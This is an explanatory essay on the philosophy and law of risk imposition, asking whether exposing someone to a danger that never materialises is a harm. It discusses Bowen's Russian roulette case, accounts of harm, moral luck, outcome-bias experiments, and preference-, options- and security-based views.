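# Is Imposing a Risk Itself a Harm? The Debate in Philosophy and Law, and Its Use in the Ethics of Forecasting

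## What do "harm", "risk" and "imposing a risk" mean?

To impose a risk on someone is to make it more likely that they will be harmed. Drivers impose risks on pedestrians and surgeons impose them on patients, but usually the harm doesn't occur. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about cases where it doesn't. Some hold that being put in danger is itself a harm, some that the people endangered were wronged but not harmed, and some that they were neither wronged nor harmed. The answer affects what the state may punish and whether courts should award compensation for a danger that has passed. It also matters to the ethics of forecasting, since a forecast can expose people to a risk of losses that never occur.

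Joseph Bowen (2022) gives an example called Roulette in *‘But You Could Have Hurt Me!’*. Target is asleep. Her housemate, Shooter, enters the room, points a gun at her and plays one round of Russian roulette on her. No bullet fires, and Shooter never plays again. Suppose also that Target sleeps through it and never finds out.

That last supposition matters because, if Shooter confessed the next morning, Target might be distressed, fear a repeat, buy a lock for her door, spend nights at friends' houses or move out. Everyone in the debate can accept that these effects can be harms. But Bowen sets them aside because they come from learning about the risk and might easily not follow. This leaves a pure risk, which never leads to the injury and which the person exposed never learns of. Some writers use "pure" more loosely. Maheshwari (2021), in *On the Harm of Imposing Risk of Harm*, calls a risk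 pure if it does not turn into harm, whether or not anyone hears about it. The narrower sense is more useful here because it excludes effects such as Target's fear.

Bowen also uses the terms "outcome harm" and "risk harm". Outcome harm is the injury or loss that occurs if the risk materialises, which in Roulette would have been Target's death. Risk harm is the harm, if there is any, of merely having been exposed to the risk. The gun did not fire, so there was no outcome harm, and the dispute is about whether there was any risk harm.

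### What counts as a harm

Most of the discussion starts from the American legal philosopher Joel Feinberg. In *Harm and Self-Interest*, he held that a person suffers harm when someone invades one of their interests, and that a person has an interest in something when they have a stake in it, meaning they stand to gain or lose by how it turns out. In *Harm to Others*, Feinberg (1984) described harm as a setback to an interest, which became the standard phrase.

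A person can want something without having a stake in it. Feinberg observed that football fans who have placed no bets may badly want their team to win, but few of them have an interest in the result. The interests that count are "welfare interests" in things everyone needs whatever their aims, such as health and enough money, and "ulterior interests" in long-range goals, such as raising a family or writing a book. Feinberg conceded that defining an interest by a stake is circular, but he kept the word "stake" partly because it shows how interests and risks are connected. A stake is literally what a gambler puts at risk. In Roulette, the stake was Target's life, and she had not consented to the risk.

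A setback is a change for the worse. Philosophers have given three main answers to the question "worse than what?"

On the most common account of harm, the counterfactual account, an event harms a person if it leaves them worse off than they would have been without it. Feinberg favoured this account and Bowen adopts it. In Roulette, we would compare Target's actual life with the life she would have had if Shooter had stayed out of the room. In both, she sleeps until morning and gets up unaware of any danger. Unless being at risk was itself bad for her, she is no worse off, so on this account Shooter did not harm her.

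The counterfactual account has well-known problems. Stephen Perry (2003), in *Harm, History, and Counterfactuals*, describes a fire that burns down someone's house. A second fire would have reached the house at exactly the same moment if the first had not consumed the fuel in its path. The owner is no worse off than they would have been without the first fire, so the counterfactual account implies that it did no harm, even though it destroyed the house. The account also implies harm where there seems to be none. Unruh (2022), in *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, discusses a case in which Batman means to give Robin some golf clubs, but tries them out and decides to keep them. Robin is worse off than if Batman had not tried them, but it would be odd to call that a harm, since Robin merely missed out on a present.

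Perry's own proposal is to compare the person with how they were before. On this historical account, which Unruh calls "temporal", a person is harmed only if some relevant interest of theirs has got worse over time. Perry offers this only as a necessary condition, so not every worsening has to count as a harm. Zhou (2024), in *What it means for an event to harm*, defends a version on which an event harms a person by causing them to be worse off, measured from a historical baseline. On the historical account Target is again unharmed, because she was safe and asleep both before Shooter came in and after Shooter left. One could reply that she was worse off for the few seconds in between, when a possibly loaded gun was pointed at her, and then recovered. But that reply assumes that being in danger is already a worse condition to be in, which is the point in dispute.

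The historical account has its own awkward case, a patient born with a painful condition. The patient has not become worse off, yet plainly seems to be in a harmed state.

Cases like that lead some philosophers to adopt a non-comparative account, on which harm is a bad state in itself. Its best-known advocate, Seana Shiffrin, objects in *Harm and Its Moral Significance* (2012) that the standard models treat harms and benefits as symmetrical, although preventing or relieving a harm seems to matter more than providing a benefit of similar size. In an earlier article, which Perry quotes at length, Shiffrin described harm as the imposition of conditions that interfere with a person's efforts to make a life of her own, or that strongly conflict with what she would rationally will. Pain, illness, disability and usually death qualify. The standard difficulty for this account is the case of a very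 clever professor who takes a drug and loses a few IQ points. The professor is still very clever, so not badly off, but has surely lost something that matters.

Target felt no pain, her body was intact and nothing stopped her from doing what she was trying to do, so by those criteria she was not in a bad state. Shiffrin's wording may still cover her case, because hardly any condition is further from what a person would rationally will than having a gun fired at one's head on a gamble. Whether that is enough to make her state a bad one depends on whether being at risk is a condition someone can impose in the relevant sense, or only a fact about what might have happened next.

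Unruh combines two of these accounts, so that a person suffers harm if they are in a state of ill-being or if their well-being is lower than it was before. The combined account covers both the patient and the professor. It still does not count Target as harmed, because Target was neither in a state of ill-being nor worse off than before.

So swapping one measure of harm for another makes little difference in Roulette. Bowen separates the measure of harm from its currency, which is the kind of thing that has to go badly, such as a person's wellbeing or the satisfaction of their desires. The measures give mostly the same result for Target if only her life, health and peace of mind count. If safety from danger counted too, we would have to apply all the measures again.

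Perry thinks that imposing a risk does not in itself harm someone, at least not in the way a broken leg does. People have core interests, such as life, health, autonomy and freedom from pain, and other interests that exist only to protect the core ones. Target's interest in nobody playing Russian roulette with her, for example, derives from her interest in not being shot. Perry's "strong intuition" is that acting against a derived interest does no harm if the core ones are left untouched. Although this is only an intuition, anyone who says that risk is a harm because it sets back an interest still has to show that setting back that kind of interest is harmful.

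"Harm" can mean harm in some respect or harm on balance. Feinberg discussed a rescuer who can save a person's life only by breaking their arm, and concluded that the rescuer had not harmed the person, because the benefit outweighed the injury. Perry and Shiffrin both think the broken arm is a harm, and that saving a life may justify it. Their reading seems closer to how people talk. If benefits cancel out harms, then when a patient faces a dangerous operation that will probably do them good, the expected gain could cancel out any risk harm. Otherwise, the patient may suffer a risk harm and still be better off.

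### Harming someone and wronging them

A wrong is a violation of what someone is owed. Wrongs and harms often occur together, but each can occur without the other.

Justified self-defence harms the attacker without wronging them. Bowen notes that a person who breaks an attacker's wrist to save their own life has still harmed the attacker, even though the act was justified. Perry gives an example of a wrong without a harm, in which A promises B to turn a pirouette at a certain time and then does not bother. B made no plans around the promise and never finds out that A broke it. A violated B's right to the pirouette, but it is hard to see how B's life went worse.

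Roulette seems much like the pirouette case. Shooter did something to Target that nobody should do to anyone, but Target's life went on as before. The natural conclusion is that Shooter wronged her without harming her, though this leaves open what Shooter owed her and why.

In Feinberg's legal sense, A harms B only if A's act is also indefensible and violates B's right, so a person who fights off an attacker has not harmed anyone. Perry drops those conditions, arguing that fault and rights affect whether A is to blame or liable, not whether B got hurt. Perry's usage is better for this debate, because if the definition of harm included wrongdoing, nobody could ask whether Shooter's act was a wrong without being a harm.

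Unruh also distinguishes suffering harm from being harmed by somebody. For example, a doctor might give a dying patient a drug that slightly slows their decline. The patient still gets worse, and so suffers harm, but it would be absurd to say the doctor harmed them.

In *Can a Risk of Harm Itself Be a Harm?*, Rowe uses the name Risk Harm Thesis for the claim that a risk of harm can itself be a harm. This differs from what Maheshwari calls the Harm View, the claim that imposing a pure risk is wrong when, and because, the risk is harmful. A person could accept Rowe's thesis and reject the Harm View, for instance by holding that risk is sometimes harmful but that this is not what makes Shooter's conduct wrong. Bowen rejects the Harm View and argues that risk is either never harmful or harmful only in a small range of cases.

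### Risk, and the act of imposing it

Placani (2017), in *When the Risk of Harm Harms*, defines a risk of harm as the likelihood of harm occurring, and risking a harm as increasing that likelihood by more than a trivial amount. A risk can exist without anyone imposing it, because imposing a risk requires an agent. For example, a boulder that comes loose naturally puts the people below it at risk, but nobody has imposed that risk on them.

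As Placani acknowledges, "increasing" raises the baseline problem again, because the likelihood might be higher than it was before or higher than it would otherwise have been. The choice doesn't matter in Roulette, where Target's chance of being shot in her sleep was close to nil on either baseline. It would matter if a second housemate had been waiting in the corridor with a gun, since Target might then have been in danger anyway.

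A person can impose a risk without wanting anyone to get hurt. In Placani's example, Martin puts obstacles on the course of a drag race because he thinks danger will make the race more fun. He intends to raise the risk but would be devastated if anyone were harmed. Placani's own argument covers only risks that people impose intentionally, on others who have not consented, and with the aim of causing the harm. The term "risk imposition" is much broader and also includes careless driving.

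If a risk is a probability, its size depends on what a probability is. Three readings matter in this debate:

- **Frequency in a group.** Take a very large number of rounds played with one bullet in six chambers. The gun fires in about one round out of six, so the risk in each is one in six.
- **Someone's belief.** The risk is as high as a particular person takes it to be. If Shooter had been convinced that the gun was empty, then by Shooter's lights there was no risk at all.
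- **What the evidence supports.** The risk is whatever the available evidence makes reasonable, whatever anyone happens to think. Bowen puts Target's risk at one in six on this reading, which philosophers call evidence-relative.

Writers do not label these readings consistently. Rowe calls a risk "subjective" if its definition refers to the evidence a reasonable person would rely on, so the word can cover the evidence-relative reading as well as plain belief. Writers also disagree about which reading is correct, and some arguments against risk harm depend on the answer.

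### Why the answer matters

Bowen assumes that what Shooter did matters morally, and asks whether it matters because it was harmful. It would be convenient if the answer were yes, because harm is already important in moral, legal and political theory. Bowen gives three examples of this.

Whether risk is a harm can affect what the state may forbid. Feinberg thought that preventing harm to others always counts in favour of a criminal law. John Stuart Mill went further and thought that the state may restrict a person's liberty only where the conduct would harm others. If risk is a harm, it is easy to explain why the police may stop Shooter. Otherwise, a strict follower of Mill needs another way to justify stopping Shooter in the rounds where the gun does not go off.

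On many theories, how strong a right is depends on how much harm its holder would suffer if someone ignored it, which is why a right against torture is much stronger than a right against being slapped. Target seems to have a very strong right that Shooter not play roulette with her. But if the game did her no harm, these theories can't explain why that right is so strong.

Defensive force is the hardest of the three. Under most theories, a person may harm an attacker only in proportion to the harm this prevents. Suppose a third housemate walks in and can stop Shooter only by shooting first. If the chamber is going to be empty and pure risk is harmless, there is no harm to prevent. Shooter would then seem to keep the ordinary right not to be killed and therefore, unless some further argument rules it out, a right to fight back against the housemate trying to protect Target.

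Few people would accept that, and Bowen does not. There are other ways to deal with all three problems, and Bowen argues only that theorising would be simpler if risk were harmful. Simplicity makes the idea attractive but is no evidence that it is true. Either way, the housemate in the doorway has to act before anyone can know whether the gun will fire.

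## Why do harms that never happen complicate moral judgment?

The housemate in the doorway has to judge Shooter without knowing what will happen. More often, people judge a risky act after they know how it ended, and knowing this can change their verdict. *No luck for moral luck* (Kneer and Machery, 2019) gives a typical example. Sally drinks too much at a bar and drives home. On the way, a child stumbles in front of her car, and she hits and kills the child. John drinks just as much and drives home without incident.

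The law can punish the same behaviour very differently depending on its outcome. Cushman (2008), in *Crime and punishment*, describes two drunk drivers in Massachusetts who lose control on slick roads. The one who hits a neighbour's tree can expect a $250 fine, while the one who kills a young girl faces between two and a half and 15 years in prison. This gap seems too large, since both drivers behaved in the same way. But Cushman points out that punishing them equally doesn't seem right either, because we would have to fine someone $250 for killing a child or imprison someone for years for hitting a tree.

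### Three claims that cannot all be true

Sally wronged the child. It is less clear whether John wronged anybody. Suppose he passed several people walking home, swerved close to some of them, and none of them noticed. John then exposed them to a pure risk, and three claims about his drive all look plausible:

1. An act wrongs a person only if it harms them.
2. A pure risk harms no one.
3. John wronged the people he endangered.

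If a pure risk harms no one, John didn't harm the people he passed. If an act wrongs only those it harms, he didn't wrong them either. So anyone who thinks he wronged them must reject one of the other two claims. The main positions in the debate differ over which claim to reject.

Rowe lists Claire Finkelstein, John Oberdiek and Placani among the writers who think a pure risk can be harmful. If they are right, John may have harmed the people on the road without touching them. Placani's argument doesn't cover John, though, because he wasn't trying to hurt anyone.

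Others, including Perry and Rowe, accept that the risk did no harm but hold that a person can be wronged without being harmed. Rowe discusses a drunk driver who narrowly misses Adam, a pedestrian who is unaware of the car. He thinks it plausible that the driver wronged Adam even though the risk did not harm him. This view fits what most people would say about John, but if Adam lost nothing, it is unclear what he could complain about.

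The legal philosopher Heidi Hurd denies that imposing a risk is a wrong in itself. As Placani summarises the argument, it is viciously circular to say that a risk of a wrong is itself a wrong, because we would have to decide whether an act was a wrong by asking whether it risked one, and we would already need to know what counts as a wrong. On this view John wronged nobody. He may still deserve blame, since recklessness can be blameworthy even when it wrongs no one in particular.

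### Moral luck

Whether John wronged anyone is a separate question from whether he is as bad as Sally. Hurd's view, for example, is compatible with blaming both equally. Philosophers discuss the second question as a problem of "moral luck", a term that comes from Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel.

Nagel's essay *Moral Luck* (1979) starts from the principle that we can judge people morally only for what is within their control. Sally and John both chose to drink and to drive, and neither could control whether a child would stumble into the road. By this principle we should judge them alike, but we seem to blame Sally more.

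Nagel thought that ignoring results would not be enough, because results are only one of the things we don't control. John might never have driven drunk if he had lived within walking distance of the bar. He didn't choose the temperament that made him careless, or the events before his birth that helped to produce it. If we discount everything that depends on luck, there is hardly anything left to judge. Nagel did not conclude that we should abandon the principle or our ordinary judgments. He thought both come from the way we think about people as agents, and he doubted that the problem has a solution.

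Michael Zimmerman replies in *Taking Luck Seriously* (2002) that luck can change how much a person is responsible for without changing how blameworthy they are. In his example, two men shoot at their victims with the same intention and in the same circumstances, except that a passing bird stops one of the bullets. The man who kills his victim is responsible for more, since he is responsible for a death, but he is no more to blame than the other man. On this view, Sally is responsible for a death and John isn't, but they are equally blameworthy.

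This lets us say that something important is true of Sally but not of John, while respecting the principle about control. But the same reasoning applies to luck in opportunities. Imagine a third drinker who would have driven home that night if their car had started. By Zimmerman's reasoning, this person can be as blameworthy as John, even though they did nothing they are to blame for. Zimmerman accepted this, but many people will find it hard to believe. If we refuse to blame the third drinker, however, luck affects blame after all, since the only difference between them and John is a flat battery.

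Zimmerman's distinction also doesn't explain why the law should punish Sally so much more. Failed attempts at crimes raise the same problem. Skoczeń (2023), in *Renouncing the attempt versus perpetration distinction*, notes that if outcomes shouldn't be decisive for responsibility, treating attempts differently from completed crimes is harder to justify.

In *The Punishment That Leaves Something to Chance* (1989), David Lewis suggested a defence of punishing murder more severely than attempted murder. He imagined a court that sentences everyone who attempts murder to a lottery, in which the chance of drawing the severe penalty equals the chance of death they imposed on their victim. Everyone who imposed the same risk would get the same sentence, which is exposure to that chance, although some would draw the severe penalty and others the light one. Lewis argued that we already do something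 like this, except that the victim's fate replaces the draw, so the attacker gets the severe penalty if the victim dies. He concluded that existing practice is a disguised lottery of this kind and is just if and only if the lottery is, but he did not claim that the lottery is just.

Suppose one drunken drive in 10,000 kills somebody. Then Sally and John both ran a one in 10,000 chance of the long sentence, and Sally received it. This makes their treatment equal in one respect, but only if being exposed to that chance was part of John's punishment. That is odd if a risk does no harm unless it materializes, because then John's punishment was $250 at most. A defender of Lewis might reply that John, unlike the people he drove past, could know about his risk and worry about it. But many drunk drivers don't think about it.

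### How people judge

The puzzle about moral luck assumes that people judge unlucky agents more harshly than lucky ones. Psychologists have tested this since at least the 1960s.

The best-known experiments on judging decisions by their results are by Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*. They gave 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania descriptions of medical decisions and asked them to rate the thinking behind each one from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician decides to go ahead with a bypass operation on a 55-year-old man. The operation would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but it kills 8% of patients. When the operation succeeded, the students rated the decision 0.85 on average. When the man died, they rated the same decision −0.05. Across all the matched cases, success raised the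 rating by an average of 0.70 of a point.

Judging a decision by its result is sometimes reasonable. Baron and Hershey point out that if we don't know what the decision-maker knew, a bad outcome is some evidence of a bad decision. That is why they gave participants the probabilities. In a later experiment, the gambles depended on a fair roulette wheel, and participants gave ratings from −30 to 30. A man who turned down a certain $200 for an 80% chance of $300 was rated 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. Ratings also depended on the results of gambles nobody took. A man who chose the certain $200 was rated 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

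The researchers asked eight people in the first experiment whether a decision's outcome ought to count in rating it, and seven said no. Those seven still gave higher ratings to the decisions that turned out well.

The original study had only twenty students, but a larger replication found the same effect. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the bypass case in a preregistered online study of 692 people. When the physician made the decision, participants rated it 1.36 points higher after a success than after a failure, compared with 0.90 in the original. Some of the increase may come from a change in design. Each new participant saw only one outcome, whereas the students had seen both, and many of them had remembered their earlier answers and repeated them. Most of the new participants thought that outcomes should count, but even the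 44 who leaned towards thinking they should not rated successful decisions 0.75 of a point higher.

These experiments asked about the quality of decisions. Cushman asked about morality, and found that the answer depends heavily on the question. In one story, Jenny is welding metal that her partner is holding. Cushman varied whether Jenny believed that the heat would burn her partner's hand, whether she wanted it to, and whether it did. With eight such stories and 160 people for each question, Cushman then calculated how much of the variation in the average ratings each factor explained:

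| Question about the agent | Belief | Desire | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| How wrong was the behaviour? | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| Was it permissible or forbidden? | 63% | 21% | 3% |
| How much blame does the agent deserve? | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| How much should we punish the agent? | 38% | 30% | 20% |

Cushman found that outcomes barely affected ratings of wrongness but substantially affected blame and punishment. Cushman's explanation is that people judge in two ways at once. They consider what the agent had in mind when acting, and they also look at an injury and ask who caused it. When nobody is hurt, there is no injury to trace back to anyone, which may be why people go easier on an agent who tried to hurt someone and failed. In a recent review, *Mental states*, Kupfer (2026) still presents Cushman's finding about wrongness as the standard one, and adds that people also infer from outcomes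 what the agent must have been thinking.

Kneer and Machery doubted whether the puzzle about moral luck exists. In most earlier studies, each participant had seen either the lucky agent or the unlucky one, so no participant had compared the two. Kneer and Machery wrote a story about a mother who leaves her two-year-old son beside a full bath for five minutes while she answers the phone. In one version she returns to find him dead, and in the other he is still standing where she left him.

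Among 196 people who each read one version, those who read about the death judged the mother more harshly, by 0.44 standard deviations for wrongness, 0.39 for blame and 0.79 for punishment. Among another 95 people who read both versions, the differences were smaller, at 0.16 for wrongness, 0.24 for blame and 0.47 for punishment. Most of them rated the two mothers identically, including 89% for wrongness and 87% for blame, but only 64% for punishment. The pattern was similar in a second story, about a toymaker who uses paint without testing it for lead. Of 320 people, 89% judged the lucky and unlucky toymakers equally wrong and 83% judged them equally blameworthy, but only 55% would punish them equally.

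Kneer and Machery conclude that the puzzle doesn't arise, because on reflection most people don't think that Sally is more blameworthy than John. There is good evidence that few people think she is when they see both cases. Some participants may have wanted to look consistent, although that wouldn't explain why so many still chose different punishments. The results also don't show whether the majority is right, and they don't address Nagel's worry about luck in character and circumstances. The strongest remaining part of the puzzle is Lewis's question of why we punish people differently when we think them equally to blame.

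The results also conflict with Cushman's finding that blame depends on outcomes much as punishment does. In Kneer and Machery's studies, judgments of blame resembled judgments of wrongness, and only punishment differed. The kind of story may matter. Cushman's agents differed in whether they believed they would hurt someone and whether they wanted to, while a drunk driver is usually just careless. Nobes (2023) observes that most researchers have varied only intention and outcome, and that few have looked at negligence. In *They should have known better*, a pair of studies of a driver, outcomes had a fairly slight effect on blame and wrongness, mostly because people thought the driver more negligent when things went badly. But most participants chose severe punishment only if the driver was negligent and the outcome was bad.

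These findings don't show which of the three claims about John is false. The experimenters asked how wrong the behaviour was. Hurd could accept all their findings, because a person can call John's drive very wrong without thinking that he wronged the people he passed.

### Judging before and after the fact

Kneer and Machery note that everyday moral and legal judgment is more like the experiments in which people saw a single case. A jury in Sally's trial doesn't also hear about John. People who see only one case tend to misjudge the risk as well as the person. In another of their studies, 566 people each read one version of the bath story and estimated the chance of an accident. Those who knew that the boy had died put it at 59% on average, and the others at 47%.

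People who judge after the fact also miss most of the cases where nothing happened. As Baron and Hershey remark, we don't usually set up commissions of inquiry into decisions that turned out well. Nobody investigates John, and he may well drive home drunk again next week. Similarly, a medical procedure that kills one patient in a thousand has about a 90% chance of causing no deaths among its first hundred patients, so a hospital that looked only at results would probably find nothing wrong with it. In *Good intentions, unintended consequences*, Rostami-Tabar, Greene and colleagues (2025) also use the example of a drunk driver who gets home safely, and ask what we should think of badly designed forecasting procedures that put people at unjustifiable risk without any visible harm. Italy put earthquake experts on trial over what they had told the public in L'Aquila only after more than 300 people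 had died.

Judging before the fact avoids this, because the judgment depends on what a person could have known when they acted. A police officer can stop John on his way home without waiting for an accident. But the risk is often hard to estimate, and even an accurate estimate would lead to the same verdict on Sally and John, since they took the same risk. The child's parents have a complaint against Sally that nobody has against John, and a judgment based only on the decision to drive would leave that complaint out.

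## Does being at risk make a person worse off even if nothing happens?

The people John passed on his drunken drive got home unhurt and never noticed his car, so anyone who thinks he harmed them has to say what they lost. Philosophers have made four main suggestions. These people didn't get their wish to be out of danger, and they may also have lost some of their options, lost some of their security, or suffered an affront to their dignity.

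### Wanting to be safe

Finkelstein (2003), in *Is Risk a Harm?*, argued that unwanted risks are harmful. As Rowe sets out the reasoning, getting what we prefer benefits us and not getting it harms us. Other things being equal, we prefer not to face a chance of harm. On this view, if Shooter plays Russian roulette with Target, Shooter lowers her welfare whether or not the gun fires, because she would certainly prefer that nobody played it with her.

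According to the desire theory of wellbeing, a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want. Finkelstein's argument requires only the weaker claim that unsatisfied desires are one of the things that are bad for us. But someone who thinks that only pleasure and pain matter would reject the argument, because Target felt nothing.

The desire theory suits pure risks because a person can fail to get what they want without noticing. If someone wants their partner to be faithful, an affair frustrates that desire even if it stays secret. Target was asleep and not thinking about guns, but Bowen takes a person's actual desires to be roughly those they would have if asked.

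Perry, John Oberdiek and the legal scholar Matthew Adler have objected to this view with a dilemma about which desires count, though Oberdiek and Adler agree with Finkelstein that risk can be harmful.

Suppose first that whether a person is worse off depends on their actual desires. Perry points out that people can prefer almost anything, so risk would not harm someone who preferred to be at risk. Oberdiek objects more broadly that people often want, out of ignorance, things that are bad for them. Bowen illustrates this with a case from the philosopher Chris Heathwood, in which someone wants a slice of cherry pie, unaware that they have developed a severe allergy to cherries. If their actual desires determine what is good for them, eating the pie makes their life go better, which seems absurd.

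To avoid this, we could count only the desires a person would have if they knew all the facts. Nobody who knew about the allergy would want the pie. But from the perspective of someone who knows all the facts, as Oberdiek puts it, "risk just disappears". A fully informed Target would also know whether the gun was going to fire, so she would either face certain injury or have nothing to object to.

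Bowen thinks the preference view survives both halves of the dilemma. Perry is right that a risk would not harm someone who didn't mind it, but this follows from the desire theory, which many people accept precisely because it makes a good life depend on a person's own attitudes. Eating the pie may be good for the person in one respect but bad for them overall, since an allergic reaction frustrates many of their other desires. If two people eat the pie and fall ill, but only one of them wanted it, that person's life seems to go slightly better than the other's. Bowen doubts that this reply always works. Someone may choose one treatment over another only because they wrongly believe it will be painless, and it is hard to see what desire they satisfy by choosing it.

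The problem about full information has a neater answer, because a person can be well informed and still have a risk to avoid. If the allergy causes a reaction only half the time, a person can know this before eating the pie without knowing whether they will react this time. Somebody who knew every present fact might be able to work out the result if the future is already determined, so Bowen suggests asking what a reasonably informed person would want. Oberdiek had allowed that something like this might be possible. A reasonably informed Target would know that the gun had one bullet in six chambers, and she would object strongly.

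### Is safety only a means?

Bowen has a different objection to the preference view. We want some things for their own sake and others only for what they lead to. Heathwood gives the example of Dan, who wants it to snow in the mountains so that he can go skiing. It snows, but Dan doesn't go. Getting the snow he wanted does him no good, because he wanted it only for the skiing.

Bowen adapts another example from Derek Parfit to support the same conclusion. Someone wants an apple. In one world they can reach it from the ground, and in another they need to use a nearby ladder. In the second world they satisfy two desires, one for the apple and one for the ladder. If desires for mere means counted, their life would go better in the world where the apple was harder to reach. That can't be right, so it seems that only desires for things wanted for their own sake affect how well people's lives go.

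Dan got the snow but not the skiing he wanted it for, so he gained nothing. Target presumably wants not to be at risk because she doesn't want anyone to shoot her, and nobody shot her. She briefly went without safety but kept the life and health she wanted it for, so by the same reasoning she lost nothing. Perry reached a similar conclusion about derived interests but relied mainly on intuition, whereas Bowen gives an argument.

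Bowen imagines a woman named Bloggs to show that the desire for safety is derivative. If Bloggs suffered a certain injury, she would receive exactly enough compensation to make her indifferent to whether it happens, even allowing for any anxiety and dislike of uncertainty. Yet she still wants not to be at risk of the injury, which seems very odd. Our ordinary desire to be out of danger isn't odd, and the obvious explanation is that we, unlike Bloggs, also want not to be hurt.

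Some people may nevertheless want safety for its own sake. Bowen accepts that a risk could then harm them, but points out that it would not harm anyone who wanted safety only to avoid injury. This difference is strange, because if two people slept in the same room and Shooter played one round on each of them, she might harm only the one with the more unusual desire. What Shooter did would still matter morally in both cases, so harm could not be the reason it mattered.

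People who learn about a past danger often wish it had never happened, even though they know they are safe. Whether this shows that they want more than to avoid injury depends on the danger. A person who learned that a branch had almost fallen on them one night might shudder and then forget about it, whereas Target would probably keep thinking about what Shooter did. If so, she may mind how Shooter treated her rather than the one-in-six chance itself.

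In *Undesirably risky affairs*, Zhou (2024) defends the preference view, while acknowledging that it is "widely unpopular", and argues that people exposed to unwanted risks of harm can suffer harm. Zhou considers the strongest objection to be that risk harm doesn't exist, and also replies to critics who think that accepting risk harm would have undesirable consequences.

Zhou's Cambridge doctoral thesis, *Harm and risks of harm* (2022), combines the historical account of harm with the view that being worse off means having lower wellbeing. Zhou concludes that, given a desire-based account of wellbeing, exposure to an unwanted risk can be enough to harm someone.

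Combining the two accounts gives some support to the idea that Target was worse off for the few seconds when the gun was pointing at her. That idea alone assumes that danger is bad for her, but the desire theory gives a reason. Target was as safe as she would want to be before Shooter came in, and then for a few seconds she wasn't. To rely on this reason, a defender of the view has to show either that people want safety for its own sake or that desires for mere means count, despite the ladder example.

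### Losing options

Oberdiek thinks that imposing a risk on people harms them by taking away options, much as laying a trap does. Suppose someone hides a trap on a path. People who happen to take another route feel no effect, but the trap has still removed the option of stepping where it lies, or at least made it unacceptable. With enough traps, a person could hardly go anywhere.

This matters because, on the philosopher Joseph Raz's theory of autonomy, people can run their own lives only if they have an adequate range of worthwhile options. Losing an option can reduce someone's autonomy even if they would never have taken it. Oberdiek grants that a pure risk does no material harm, but holds that it can set back a person's interest in autonomy. Rowe compares this idea to Nagel's remark that a person's life includes much that happens outside their body and mind. Deception and betrayal may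 be examples, and if a secret betrayal can make someone's life go worse, perhaps a hidden trap can too.

Placani quotes Oberdiek applying this to a shooting. A bullet passes just beside your head and you don't notice. If you had moved to the left, it would have killed you, so for a moment you were less free to move safely than you thought.

Bowen tests the account with a simpler case called Two Doors. Chooser can go through door A or door B, each of which leads to something valuable. Locker locks door B. Chooser picks door A and never finds out that B was locked. She gets what she chose, but on Raz's theory her choice is not autonomous, because she had fewer options than she thought. If autonomy is part of wellbeing, Locker has harmed her.

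Not everyone would accept this description of Chooser. If there had been ten doors instead of two, she might still have had enough good options. Bowen suggests one possible reply, that losing any option reduces a person's autonomy to some extent. Other theories of autonomy don't require a range of options. Bowen constructs one from the work of Serena Olsaretti, on which a choice can fail to be autonomous if someone makes it because they have no acceptable alternative. Chooser thought that both doors were open and picked the one she preferred, so her choice could still be autonomous. Bowen doesn't decide between the theories, but the options account is weaker because it depends on a controversial one.

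The account is harder to apply to Target. She was asleep, so it is hard to name an option that Shooter took away. Shooter put all her future choices at risk but took none of them from her. Bowen illustrates this by adding a second stage to Two Doors, where Chooser has another choice to make whichever door she uses. She goes through door A and chooses freely between two further options. Locker may have spoiled her first choice, and she might never have reached the second if she had tried the locked door. But she did reach it, and nothing was wrong with it. Target likewise woke up with all her future choices still available.

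Two Doors also differs from Roulette in that Door B was definitely locked, and the only uncertainty was whether Chooser would try it. The case therefore shows at most that removing an option can be harmful, while the argument about Roulette needs a mere probability of removing one to be harmful.

A review on Jotwell, a website where legal scholars discuss recent research, raises a related problem for Oberdiek's work. The reviewer imagines someone eating dinner while another person secretly points a revolver at them and pulls the trigger on an empty chamber. Once the danger has passed, the diner has the same options as before, so it is unclear how the risk affected their autonomy. One could answer that a temporary loss is still a loss. Someone locked in their bedroom overnight can't leave, even if they sleep through it and the door is open again by morning. But that seems too small a harm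 to explain the diner's serious complaint against the person with the revolver.

A comment on the same review gives an example of how the number of options a risk removes can be a poor measure of its seriousness. Suppose you are sitting in a chair and plan to stay there. One attacker aims a gun that will kill you only if you sit still. Another sets up a device that will kill you if you move at all. The gun is far more likely to kill you because you plan to stay seated, but on Oberdiek's account the device seems much worse because the gun removes only the option of sitting still, while the device removes every other option.

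The options account also leaves out people who can't make autonomous choices, such as Bowen's examples of very young children, people with severe mental disabilities and people in the later stages of Alzheimer's disease. If someone played Russian roulette on a baby, the baby would lose no worthwhile options, because it had none to choose from. Killing the baby would deprive it of the chance to grow up and live autonomously, but if it survives, it keeps that chance. It would be very strange if Shooter harmed Target but could do the same to a baby without harming it. Placani makes a similar point about firing a gun at a person in a coma.

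The political theorist Maria Paola Ferretti also focuses on options but drops Raz's idea of autonomy. According to Maheshwari and Nyholm's *Dominating Risk Impositions* (2022), she understands freedom as the absence of external obstacles. How free a person is depends on how many options they have, including which ones they can carry out together. If there is a trap on the path, for example, a walker may be able to take the path or get home for dinner, but not both. Ferretti thinks imposing a risk is wrong because it reduces people's freedom in this way, and because respecting them as moral agents means leaving them a certain amount of freedom.

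This account doesn't depend on how people make up their minds, so it avoids the dispute about whether Chooser's decision was autonomous. But Bowen thinks it faces much the same problems with infants and with the sleeping Target. It also isn't strictly an account of harm, because a person can become less free without becoming worse off. Someone could accept everything Ferretti claims and still hold that Shooter wronged Target without harming her.

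### Security and planning

The philosopher Seth Lazar argues that Target was harmed because her survival depended on luck. On his view, we have an important interest in being secure, and people set back that interest when they avoidably leave us relying on luck to escape a wrongful harm.

Bowen finds reasons in Lazar's work to think that being at risk makes a person worse off even if nothing happens. Security gives us peace of mind and lets us plan, but Target slept soundly, so this doesn't apply to pure risks. People who depend on luck also have less control over their lives, and therefore less autonomy. This does apply to pure risks, but it has the same problems as the options account, since a baby, for example, has little control over its life to begin with.

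The third reason is that other people's goodwill towards us may itself make us better off. Bowen doubts this, except perhaps where we have a valuable relationship with them. Shooter and Target share a home, and if they were also friends, Target's life would plausibly be worse than she believed. But it would be worse because of Shooter's attitude, not the risk, since Target would have had just as false a friend if Shooter had planned the game and then failed to find the gun.

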